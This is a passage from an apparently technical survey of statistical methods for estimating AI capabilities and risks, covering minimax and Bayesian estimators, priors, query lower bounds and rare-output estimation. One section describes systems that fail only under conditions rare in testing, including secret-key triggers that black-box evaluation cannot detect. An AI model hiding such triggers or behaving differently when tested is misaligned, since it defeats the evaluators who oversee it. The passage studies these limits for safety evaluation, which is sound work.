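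Manski describes two replies to Chernoff. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that consistency rules like this one are not enough to judge a criterion without considering the context. Manski adds that the inconsistency does no obvious harm, because when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. This defence is weak, since an estimator that ignores the test can also be undominated. A better defence is that the new option in the release example changes how much the developer could save in the dangerous world. But this defence doesn't apply to the comparison of estimators, where always reporting 50% creates no new opportunity.

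### Limits on every estimator

A prior that makes estimation hard gives a lower bound on the maximum risk of every estimator. Researchers have used such priors to show that supporting some capability claims requires very many queries or extra assumptions.

Wu and colleagues use such a prior to prove the earlier result that estimating failure rates in m unrelated environments to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² queries. In their prior, a coin toss for each environment sets the system's failure rate to either 50% + 2ε or 50% − 2ε. If ε is 5 percentage points, the rate is 60% or 40%, and an estimate within 5 points would show which. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per environment, and queries in one environment give no information about the others. An evaluator with far fewer than m/ε² queries will therefore have too few in at least one environment. Estimating only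 the highest failure rate is no easier, since any environment could be the worst.

When environments overlap, an evaluator needs fewer queries because one query can count for several environments. Suppose 100 customers each use the system for a different half of the task types in a common pool. An evaluator can draw task types from the whole pool and, for each customer, average the results on that customer's types. About half of all queries count for any one customer, so 2,000 queries yield about 1,000 results per customer. Getting 1,000 results for each customer by testing them separately would take 100,000 queries.

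Wu and colleagues measure overlap by how much more often an environment uses an item than the evaluator draws it. They average this ratio over the environment's own items and take the highest average over all environments. Under the best way of drawing items, this number is 2 or less in the example with customers, and it is m for m equally tested environments with nothing in common. The number of queries needed is at most proportional to

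(overlap number) × log(m/δ)/ε²,

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. They also prove that the overlap number is unavoidable for a broad class of protocols, though not yet for all of them.

For rule-like abilities, their prior gives equal weight to the two kinds of system in the earlier example, one perfect and one that fails on a hidden block of neighbouring inputs. If the number of queries times the length of the block is at most a quarter of the number of inputs, every evaluator has at least a 3/8 chance of misjudging the number of failures by about half the block's length or more. This can be true even when the evaluator makes more queries than there are bits in a full description of the system. *Black-box* tests, in which the evaluator sees only the system's outputs, therefore need an assumption that links the tested inputs to the untested ones.

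### Conditions that are rare in testing

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies systems that behave differently under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car that developers test with hardly any snow and then sell in a snowy region.

Suppose the condition appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs but in 20% of inputs in real use, and the evaluator makes 1,000 random test queries. In one world, the system never fails. In the other, it fails whenever the condition is present and otherwise behaves the same as in the first. Its failure rate in use is 0% in the first world and 20% in the second.

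The probability that none of the 1,000 queries contains the condition is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the evaluator sees the same results in both worlds and has to give the same estimate. An estimate of 5%, for example, is off by 5 points in one world and 15 in the other. The two errors add up to at least 20 points for any estimate, so their average is at least 10. Since the queries miss the condition about 90% of the time, every estimator has an expected error of at least 9 points in one of the worlds.

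Srivastava's general formula for the floor is

(r × L/4)(1 − s)ⁿ,

where s is the condition's frequency in testing, r its frequency in use, L the difference in average loss with and without the condition, and n the number of queries. In the example, it gives about 4.5 points. This is half the floor from the direct calculation, because Srivastava's proof counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two possible values.

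The floor falls as the number of queries grows. With about 30,000 queries, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once. The result also assumes that the evaluator draws queries at random from the test distribution and has no data from real use, but an evaluator who suspects that snow matters can test the car in snow.

Srivastava's floor is much lower for evaluators who choose their own queries. The floor depends on a condition that could be anywhere among the possible inputs, so on average the condition is as rare in use as in testing. With 1,000 queries and a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the floor is only about 0.002 percentage points. To get a large gap against such evaluators, Srivastava assumes the condition is a kind of code that only someone with a secret key can produce. This relies on unproven but standard assumptions in cryptography. Srivastava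 doesn't claim that typical AI systems contain hidden conditions of either kind.

### Looking inside the system

The two-world proof requires that the evaluator see the same evidence in both worlds. If the systems differ internally, an evaluator who can inspect them may be able to tell them apart even when all their test outputs are the same.

Srivastava considers a *probe*, a procedure that reads a system's internal state and flags inputs on which it detects the condition. Suppose the probe flags 90% of inputs with the condition and 10% of those without. If it flags 26% of inputs from real use, the true frequency of the condition in real use is (26% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 20%. Srivastava combines this frequency with estimates of the loss with and without the condition to calculate the total risk in use.

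But this calculation requires inputs from real use. If the evaluator can also judge the system's answers to those inputs, a probe isn't necessary. By a standard bound, the failure rate among 600 random inputs from real use is within 5 percentage points of the true rate with at least 90% probability. A probe is more useful when the answers are hard to judge, or when it reveals a hidden condition that the evaluator can test directly. Srivastava assumes that an accurate probe exists and that the evaluator knows its error rates, which may be hard to establish for a condition nobody has seen.

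### The least plausible world

The main objection to minimax is that the least plausible world can determine the report. Suppose the evaluator adds to the three-world table a world in which the true time horizon is 256 hours. The minimax report rises from 11.3 to about 114 hours, even if everyone thinks the new world has a probability of one in a million. If the score was accurate and the true horizon is 4 hours, the loss rises from 1.5 to 4.8.

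The usual argument for minimax is that it needs no prior. Wald, as quoted by Manski, thought minimax reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald rejected the Bayesian philosophy of probability in 1939 but used priors as a mathematical tool.

Wald applied the same reasoning to the amount of testing needed. In 1943, a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells used far too many rounds. Wald devised a procedure that stops as soon as the results are clear enough. The expected number of rounds depends on which hypothesis is true, and he could not find a procedure that minimised it under both. He suggested minimising the larger of the two expected numbers when nobody knows how often each hypothesis is true.

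Minimax has an advantage when people disagree about probabilities. A developer and a regulator may never agree on how likely poor elicitation is, but both can verify that a report of 11.3 hours has a loss of at most 2.5 in all three worlds. They still have to agree on the losses and on which worlds to include. Choosing the worlds requires much of the same judgment as choosing a prior, but it is cruder because each world counts either fully or not at all.

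The charge is therefore stronger when evaluators add extreme worlds just to be safe than when they would take every world on the list seriously. Evaluators can check this by writing out the least favourable prior. Before the 256-hour world was added, this prior gave an inflated score a probability of 5/6 and an accurate one zero. An evaluator who finds these probabilities absurd also has good reason to doubt the report of 11.3 hours.

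A similar objection applies to the impossibility results, because an evaluator may think it very unlikely that a system fails only on one small block of inputs, or only when it receives a secret code. The proofs show that an evaluator who wants a guarantee for every possible system has to rule these cases out by some means other than more black-box tests of the same kind. They don't show that such systems are common or that ordinary estimates are usually wrong.

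## Bayes risk and the choice of prior

Under minimax, even a very implausible world can determine the report. A prior avoids this by giving such worlds little weight. But the evaluator then has to assign each world a probability, and small differences in those probabilities can change the report.

### Averaging over worlds

The Bayes risk of an estimator d under a prior π is its average risk over the worlds:

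r(π, d) = Σ π(w) R(w, d).

If the worlds form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a system makes eight attempts at one kind of task and succeeds X times, and the prior gives equal weight to every success probability t. The average of t(1 − t) is then 1/6, and the three earlier estimators compare as follows under squared error.

| Estimator | Bayes risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
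| X/8 | 0.0208 | 0.0313 |
| (X + 1)/10 | 0.0167 | 0.0200 |
| (X + √2)/(8 + 2√2) | 0.0171 | 0.0171 |

The minimax estimator in the last row is only about 2% worse than the best one under this prior.

Finding the best estimator looks difficult, because it has to specify a report for every possible result. But Bayes risk averages the loss over both worlds and test results, and we can take the two averages in either order. If we average over the worlds first, we get

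r(π, d) = Σ P(x) × E[L(w, d(x)) | x],

where the sum runs over the results x. Each term contains the report for only one result, so we can choose each report separately. The best one minimises the expected loss given that result, so the earlier rule for choosing a report after a test also gives the lowest Bayes risk. Statisticians call the resulting procedure a *Bayes estimator*.

With equal weights on every t, all nine possible numbers of successes are equally likely. After six successes, the updated distribution of t has a mean of 70% and a variance of 0.0191. Reporting 70% therefore has an expected loss of 0.0191, while reporting the observed rate of 75% has an expected loss of 0.0216. The Bayes risk in the table, 0.0167, is the average of the nine variances.

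A different prior can favour a different estimator. All three risks depend on t only through t(1 − t), so the prior affects this comparison only through its average of t(1 − t). X/8 has the lowest Bayes risk if that average is below about 0.118, and the minimax estimator has the lowest if it is above about 0.176. If an evaluator is sure that t is either 5% or 95%, the average is 0.0475 and the evaluator should prefer X/8.

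### How a small change can switch the report

In the table with three worlds, the true time horizon is 2, 4 or 16 hours, and the loss function weights underestimates five times as heavily as overestimates. Here are the expected losses for two sets of probabilities that the evaluator might assign to these worlds after seeing the reading of 4 hours.

| Report | Probabilities 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
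|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| 2 hours | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 hours | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 hours | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Moving a tenth of the probability from the 2-hour world to the 16-hour world changes the best report from 4 hours to 16. If p is the probability of the 16-hour world, reporting 16 hours instead of 4 increases the loss by 2 in each of the other two worlds and reduces it by 10 in the 16-hour world. The expected loss therefore changes by 2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p, which is zero when p is 1/6.

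The expected loss is much less sensitive to the prior than the report is. If the evaluator's probability falls on the wrong side of 1/6, the expected loss rises by 12 times the distance between 1/6 and the right probability. An error of 5 percentage points therefore adds at most 0.6. But readers who see only the published figure, 4 or 16 hours, could mistake a small disagreement about elicitation for a fourfold disagreement about capability. Robert and Rousseau think every Bayesian analysis should check how much its conclusions depend on the prior. Here the evaluator can show this by publishing the switching point of 1/6.

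### Flat priors

Equal weights don't necessarily give an evaluator who knows little a neutral prior. Robert and Rousseau point out that the weights stop being equal when we change the scale. For example, a prior that is flat in the success probability t is not flat in the log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)).

With X successes in eight attempts, a prior that is flat in the log-odds gives an estimate of X/8, provided the results are mixed. A prior that is flat in the success probability t gives (X + 1)/10. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that produces equivalent priors on every scale, and here it gives (X + ½)/9. For seven successes, the three estimates are 87.5%, 80% and 83.3% respectively. The choice of prior matters more for time horizons. If the horizon lies between 1 and 16 hours, a prior that is flat in hours assigns a 53% probability to horizons above 8 hours, while one that is flat in doublings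 assigns 25%.

Some evaluators avoid priors. The statistics toolkit in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses confidence intervals instead, although the paper accepts that Bayesian methods have advantages for small samples. It also notes that people tend to misread confidence intervals as the probability statements that Bayesian methods provide.

### Where a prior could come from

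Results on related benchmarks are one possible source. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, built a prior from about 17.7 million public test responses. They wanted to predict how often a system would succeed on a new benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results there. Their estimate after s successes in n attempts is

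(2m + s)/(2 + n),

where m is the prior mean, based on other benchmarks. The prior therefore counts as much as two attempts. With m = 0.5 and eight attempts, this is the familiar (X + 1)/10.

Ergun and colleagues tried several priors on 79 combinations of system and benchmark. The table gives the forecasts' squared error, averaged over different numbers of observed results, from 0 to 31. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

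| Prior mean | Weight of the prior, in attempts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1996 |
| From other benchmarks | 2 | 0.2003 |
| From other benchmarks | 8 | 0.2094 |
| From other benchmarks | 32 | 0.2288 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2320 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2420 |

The public data did not improve on a prior mean of 0.5, and giving them more weight made the forecasts worse. This is weak evidence against using related benchmarks, because 46 of the 79 combinations had too little data on the particular system and used an overall average close to 0.5. Ergun and colleagues had also tuned their method on these combinations. A bad prior mean did little lasting harm, since prior means of 0.1 and 0.9 lead to estimates only 4.8 percentage points apart after 31 results.

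A *hierarchical model* estimates the weight of the prior instead of fixing it. It treats the success rates of earlier systems as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread. If earlier systems had very similar success rates, the model pulls the estimate for a new system strongly towards their average.

Inferring the prior from earlier systems goes wrong when the new system is unlike them. Suppose most earlier systems succeeded on 10% to 30% of tasks, and the inferred prior has a mean of 20% and counts as much as 40 attempts. A new system then succeeds in seven of eight attempts. The estimate is (8 + 7)/(40 + 8), or 31%, which is implausibly low given that result.

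The evaluator can guard against this by allowing a 10% chance that the new system is of a different kind, with every success rate equally likely. After seven successes, the estimate is then 79%, because a system like the earlier ones would be extremely unlikely to produce that result. After two successes, it is 21%, almost the same as without the 10% allowance.

A prior can also come from a trend over time. If the last system had a time horizon of 4 hours and horizons double every four months, a system released eight months later should have a horizon of about 16 hours. With a doubling time of six months, the forecast is about 10 hours. A new training method could also break the trend. The trend describes measured horizons, so if evaluators elicited every earlier system equally badly, it will predict the next measurement well but underestimate the true horizon.

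Evaluators can also base a prior on expert estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see each other's, and revise their own. It collects estimates from human experts and language models for a Bayesian network, which models how uncertain quantities depend on each other. But experts' knowledge comes from earlier systems, so they could all be wrong in the same way about a surprising new one.

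Turning a rough judgement into a prior can also add unintended precision. Robert and Rousseau describe a food-safety study in which earlier models gave a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 that a contaminated chicken spreads bacteria in a home. The researchers turned this range into a prior that counts as much as 16 observations. If an evaluator used the same prior for a system that succeeded in all eight attempts, the estimated success rate would be only 67%.

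### A Bayesian model of capability

A single success rate doesn't explain why a system fails. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) introduced *measurement layouts* in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Measurement layouts estimate several capabilities of one system from its pattern of successes and failures. The researchers first applied them to 68 AI agents from a competition to find a reward in a simulated 3D arena.

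1. Describe the demands of each task. Here, these are the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it is to the left or right of the agent or behind it.
2. Give the agent an unknown navigation ability, visual ability, left-right bias and noise level, each with a prior that is meant to be uninformative.
3. Compare each ability with the matching demands. An S-shaped curve turns the difference into a probability of coping with that part of the task.
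4. Multiply the probabilities for navigation and vision, since an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from navigating well, and adjust for noise.
5. Update all the unknown quantities together, using the agent's results on the tasks. This requires simulation because there is no simple formula.
6. To predict success on a new task, put its demands into the model.

One agent, Juohmaru, succeeded on 54% of the 69 tasks. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so even 69 results left much uncertainty. When Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, the model predicted results on them better than the agent's average score did, at least for agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks.

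The model's estimates can be wrong if it leaves out something that affects performance. In a second test, one team designed 30 artificial agents, and another team, which did not know the designs, estimated their abilities. One agent was designed to treat hidden objects as still existing, but only in tasks with cups. The model had no variable for the type of task, so it estimated that the agent lacked this ability. The typical error for this ability was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all 30 agents, but only 0.13 for the 13 agents whose designs used only features in the model.

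More recent work applies the method to other kinds of system. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses it to estimate how well groups of agents cooperate. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply it to six language models from Google and OpenAI in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. Two language models, one of them also among the six, rated the demands of about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks, so nobody had to design a new test. The paper's model estimates eight capabilities, including factual memory, language and planning. In this model, the weakest capability relevant to a question limits success the most.

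Prunty and colleagues state their prior for each capability, which is normal on a logarithmic scale with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. They call this weakly informative, but it gives a 95% probability to values between about 1.4 and 4.6, and the average estimates for three of the eight capabilities fell outside that range. Factual memory, for example, was estimated at 5.6 and keeping track of hidden objects at 0.3. The data were evidently strong enough to override the prior. But they had checked their method on simulated systems drawn from that same prior, so few of those systems could have had capabilities as extreme as those of the real systems.

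### What more data can correct

The model also contains an intercept, a number that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. If we raise all of a system's capabilities by one unit and lower the intercept by one, every prediction stays the same, so no amount of test data can separate the two. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate intercept for each of 20 artificial systems, the correlation between true and estimated overall capability was only 0.12. When they assumed that all systems share one intercept, the correlation rose to 0.98. The artificial systems did share one, so this test doesn't show whether real systems do.

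Unelicited ability raises the same problem. Suppose two evaluators, Anna and Ben, test a system with the best elicitation method they have. Each has a prior for the success rate with this method and an independent prior for the share of failed tasks that better elicitation would solve. Anna expects a success rate of 20% and Ben expects 80%, and each of these priors counts as much as ten tasks. Anna expects better elicitation to solve 10% of the failed tasks, and Ben expects 50%. The system then succeeds on 30% of the tasks.

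| Tasks tested | Success rate (Anna / Ben) | Capability (Anna / Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 80% | 28% / 90% |
| 10 | 25% / 55% | 33% / 78% |
| 1,000 | 29.9% / 30.5% | 37% / 65% |

After 1,000 tasks, they almost agree on the success rate but still differ by 28 percentage points on the capability. More tests of the same kind would barely change that gap, because the results contain no information about what better elicitation would achieve.

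In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) describe this as a general problem. Data don't update the prior on a partially identified quantity, so a Bayesian decision can depend on that prior even with unlimited data. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) point to a similar limit for theories of capability. Some theories explain test results by a hidden ability, while others assume only direct connections between the answers, and we often can't determine from test results which is right. An evaluator who assigns probabilities to such theories may never learn enough to revise those probabilities.

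A different kind of data would help Anna and Ben. Suppose a specialist team spends more time on 20 of the failed tasks and solves eight. If Anna's and Ben's priors about failed tasks also count as much as ten tasks each, Anna would then expect better elicitation to solve 30% of the failures, and Ben would expect 43%. Their estimates of the capability would move to about 51% and 61%. These estimates would still reflect only what this team could achieve.

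### Between Bayes and minimax

An evaluator who can't settle on one prior can use a set of them and choose the report whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest. This rule is called *gamma-minimax*. Economists call it *maxmin expected utility* when they work with gains instead of losses. The rule gives the ordinary Bayesian answer when the set contains one prior and the minimax answer when it contains all priors.

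Suppose the evaluator in the three-world example accepts both sets of probabilities in the earlier table and every mixture of them. The highest expected loss is 2.2 for reporting 4 hours, 2.0 for 8 hours and 2.1 for 16 hours. Among the five reports, Gamma-minimax therefore selects 8 hours, although that report does not have the lowest expected loss under either set of probabilities.

A *contaminated prior* is one way to choose the set. The evaluator starts with a best guess but allows that, with probability ε, some other unknown prior is right. The worst case for a report is then

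(1 − ε) × (expected loss under the best guess) + ε × (highest loss in any world).

If the best guess is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the evaluator should report 4 hours when ε is below about 7%, 8 hours when it is between 7% and 17%, and 16 hours when it is above that.

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a third compromise in 1952. The evaluator sets a cap on the highest risk and picks the procedure with the lowest Bayes risk among those that keep within it. With the same best guess and a cap of 5 on the loss in any world, the evaluator would report 8 hours. This raises the expected loss from 1.3 to 1.7 but cuts the highest loss from 10 to 5. People may find it easier to agree on such a cap than on ε, because the cap is the largest loss they are willing to accept.

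Christensen and colleagues use a prior only where data can correct it. For each possible value of the quantities the data can reveal, they find each option's highest regret across all possible values of the other unknowns. They then average these regrets, weighted by the updated probabilities, and choose the option with the lowest average.

For example, suppose a system needs safeguards if its capability is above 50%. The loss from going without them is 5 for each percentage point above the threshold, and the loss from having them unnecessarily is 1 for each point below. The evaluator assumes that better elicitation would solve at most a quarter of the failed tasks. If the success rate is 30%, the capability is at most 47.5%, so the system doesn't need safeguards.

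Now suppose that a small test leaves success rates of 10% and 50% equally likely. The average is still 30%. At 10%, the highest regret is 40 with safeguards and zero without them. At 50%, the capability could be as high as 62.5%, so the highest regret is zero with safeguards and 62.5 without them. The highest regret therefore averages 20 with safeguards and about 31 without, so the evaluator should now recommend safeguards. Someone who treated the 30% estimate as exact would make the opposite choice. Christensen and colleagues prove that these as-if decisions can perform worse than their method even in large samples.

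### Probabilities without a track record

All of these methods except pure minimax need at least a rough range of probabilities, and critics doubt that anyone can provide one for unprecedented events. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this argument about human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. The essay argues that forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory, so their numbers are guesses.

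Those guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The essay argues that a government restricting people's freedom owes the public a stronger justification than a guess.

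The essay argues that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate small risks. In its example, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Under log loss, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

That figure assumes the two predict different events. If they predict the same events, the luck they share cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. It is therefore possible in principle to detect when small risks are exaggerated, but nobody has 1,000 past events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

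The objection is weaker for most capability estimates. AI as Normal Technology itself accepts forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular benchmarks, because forecasters can build a track record on them. A prior for a success rate can draw on thousands of earlier results, but one for the score under the best possible elicitation is harder to justify because nobody observes that score.

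*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for two numbers in addition to a probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars.

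This can clarify what people disagree about. Lohn shows that two groups that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% could see equally strong evidence for it and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. But combining experts' views this way is difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that having several formulas with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

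Belief and Plausibility alone may also fail to settle a decision. Suppose the Belief that a time horizon exceeds 8 hours is 5% and the Plausibility is 40%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act when the probability is above 1/6. The developer must either act or not, but 1/6 lies between 5% and 40%, so Belief and Plausibility don't determine which.

Defenders of probabilities reply that any such choice implies some weights, even if the evaluator refuses to state them. An evaluator who reports 4 hours in the three-world example is acting as if the 16-hour world had a probability of at most 1/6, and one who reports 16 hours is acting as if it had a probability of at least 1/6. The reply also applies to AI as Normal Technology, which advises governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay asked why the policies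 shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. A government that checks its policies only against the low end of the range is in effect giving the high end little weight.

The reply is right about the mathematics, but implied weights need not be anyone's beliefs. The evaluator who used Gamma-minimax reported 8 hours, which implies a probability of 1/6 for the 16-hour world, but believed only that this probability was between 10% and 20%. Working out the implied weights still lets the evaluator check whether they are absurd, but it doesn't supply the evidence that the critics say is missing.

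## Experiments in which the true value is known

Most estimators work well in worlds that fit their assumptions. Real AI systems are a harder test, but usually nobody knows the true value. A few researchers have therefore chosen cases in which they could find it by brute force, for example by running a small model billions of times. They then gave each estimator far fewer runs and measured its error.

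### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton used three small language models with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Given an input, each model assigns a score to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary of about 48,000 and outputs the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words, and asked how often a model would output a particular rare token.

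The researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. For each model and kind of input, they then picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimator roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token, so it would estimate the probability as zero.

Two of the estimators use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a new distribution in which the rare output is more common, and correct for this by weighting each success:

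P(output) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x causes the output, otherwise 0).

Here p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution, a success on it counts as 1/100,000. In principle the estimate is right on average, but it is often zero if the search rarely finds inputs that cause the output. One version adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

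The other two estimators use *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find any input that causes the output. A model computes its scores from a list of internal numbers called activations. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) records the activations for 2¹⁶ inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. The estimate is the share of the resulting 2³² artificial activations that would produce the token. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The fourth estimator, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

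Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's experiment, although extrapolation should do better when searching for inputs is impractical. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The table shows the average Itakura-Saito loss, where lower is better.

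| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling. They concluded that QLD was limited by its independence assumption, which more samples can't correct.

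### The effect of calibration

The losses in this table are for calibrated estimates. Wu and Hilton avoided estimates of zero by replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b, and they chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. They fitted this curve separately for each method and kind of input, and always left out the token they were scoring.

Parulekar and Liu criticise this curve for requiring the true probabilities. Their own loss also uses these probabilities, but only to score the estimates, not to change them.

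Calibration also hides bias. If a method's estimates are always 1,000 times too high, the calibration curve divides them by 1,000. Wu and Hilton checked their ranking with squared log error and found the same order, but they fitted new curves for that loss. A consistent bias therefore could not have affected either ranking.

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, using the same models and kinds of input. QLD now beat both importance sampling methods by a wide margin, mainly because those methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in QLD's code, which improved its estimates.

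They added a new estimator that works on activations. It is based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

1. Score each activation by how far the target token is ahead of the best other token. The score is negative if the target is behind, and the model outputs the target once the score reaches zero.
2. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and set a threshold that about 40% of them exceed.
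3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round.

If 40% survive each round, a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The random steps have to follow the distribution of the model's activations. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so Parulekar and Liu fitted one with heavy tails, which makes extreme values fairly common. The estimates depend on this choice. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, compared with only one with the heavy-tailed distribution.

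### A ranking that reverses with the loss

The splitting method's estimates are centred closer to the truth than QLD's but vary more from token to token. QLD's estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The next table compares the raw estimates under Parulekar and Liu's loss with two settings: a = 1.5, which treats errors in both directions about equally, and a = 2, which penalises underestimates much more.

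| Loss and model | Importance sampling, by position | Importance sampling, random walk | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| a = 1.5, 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| a = 1.5, 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| a = 2, 1 layer | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| a = 2, 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| a = 2, 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

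When a = 1.5, splitting has a clearly lower average loss than QLD on two of the three models and roughly ties with it on the third. When a = 2, QLD has the lower average loss on all three, although only the loss function has changed and the estimates are the same. Ignoring the small number that keeps the loss finite, a thousandfold error in either direction has a loss of about 59 when a = 1.5. When a = 2, a thousandfold underestimate has a loss of about 992 and a thousandfold overestimate only about 5.9. QLD's upward bias therefore helps it when a = 2, while a few very low estimates greatly increase splitting's average loss.

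Much of the splitting method's loss comes from hexadecimal strings, which account for about 93% of its total on the 2-layer model when a = 2. Without them, the near tie at a = 1.5 becomes a clear win for splitting, with a loss of 19 against 52. An evaluator who chose different inputs could therefore have reached a different conclusion.

Neither method's raw estimates are accurate. An estimator that was always about 1,300 times too high would have the same loss as QLD in the first row. Someone who ignored the model and always answered "1 in 10 million" would do better than all four methods in the first three rows. All the tokens have probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so this answer is never off by more than a factor of 100, and its loss is at most 16.2. But choosing this answer requires knowing the range from which the researchers picked the tokens, which an evaluator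 normally wouldn't know.

Still, the raw estimates contain useful information, since Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods and QLD all beat the best constant after calibration. Wu and Hilton's comparison shows how well each method distinguishes rarer tokens from less rare ones, while Parulekar and Liu's shows how accurate the estimates are without calibration. An evaluator who wants both could calibrate on outputs common enough to measure by ordinary sampling. But QLD's bias grows as the output becomes rarer, so this calibration would probably undercorrect its estimates for rarer outputs.

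The true values also contain errors. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at a = 1.5. For tokens more common than about 1 in 2 million, QLD had the lower loss on the 2-layer model (14.9 against 89.2) and the 4-layer model (9.9 against 30.7), but splitting had the lower loss for every rarer group.

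Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per estimate, and the losses in the table don't include this time. Averaging several runs would help little, because repeated runs on the same token give almost the same answer.

### Agents on hard tasks

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who counts successes will need thousands of attempts to see one. Earlier that year, Phuong and colleagues had proposed two alternatives to counting.

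The *milestone method* divides the task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimate is the product of the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

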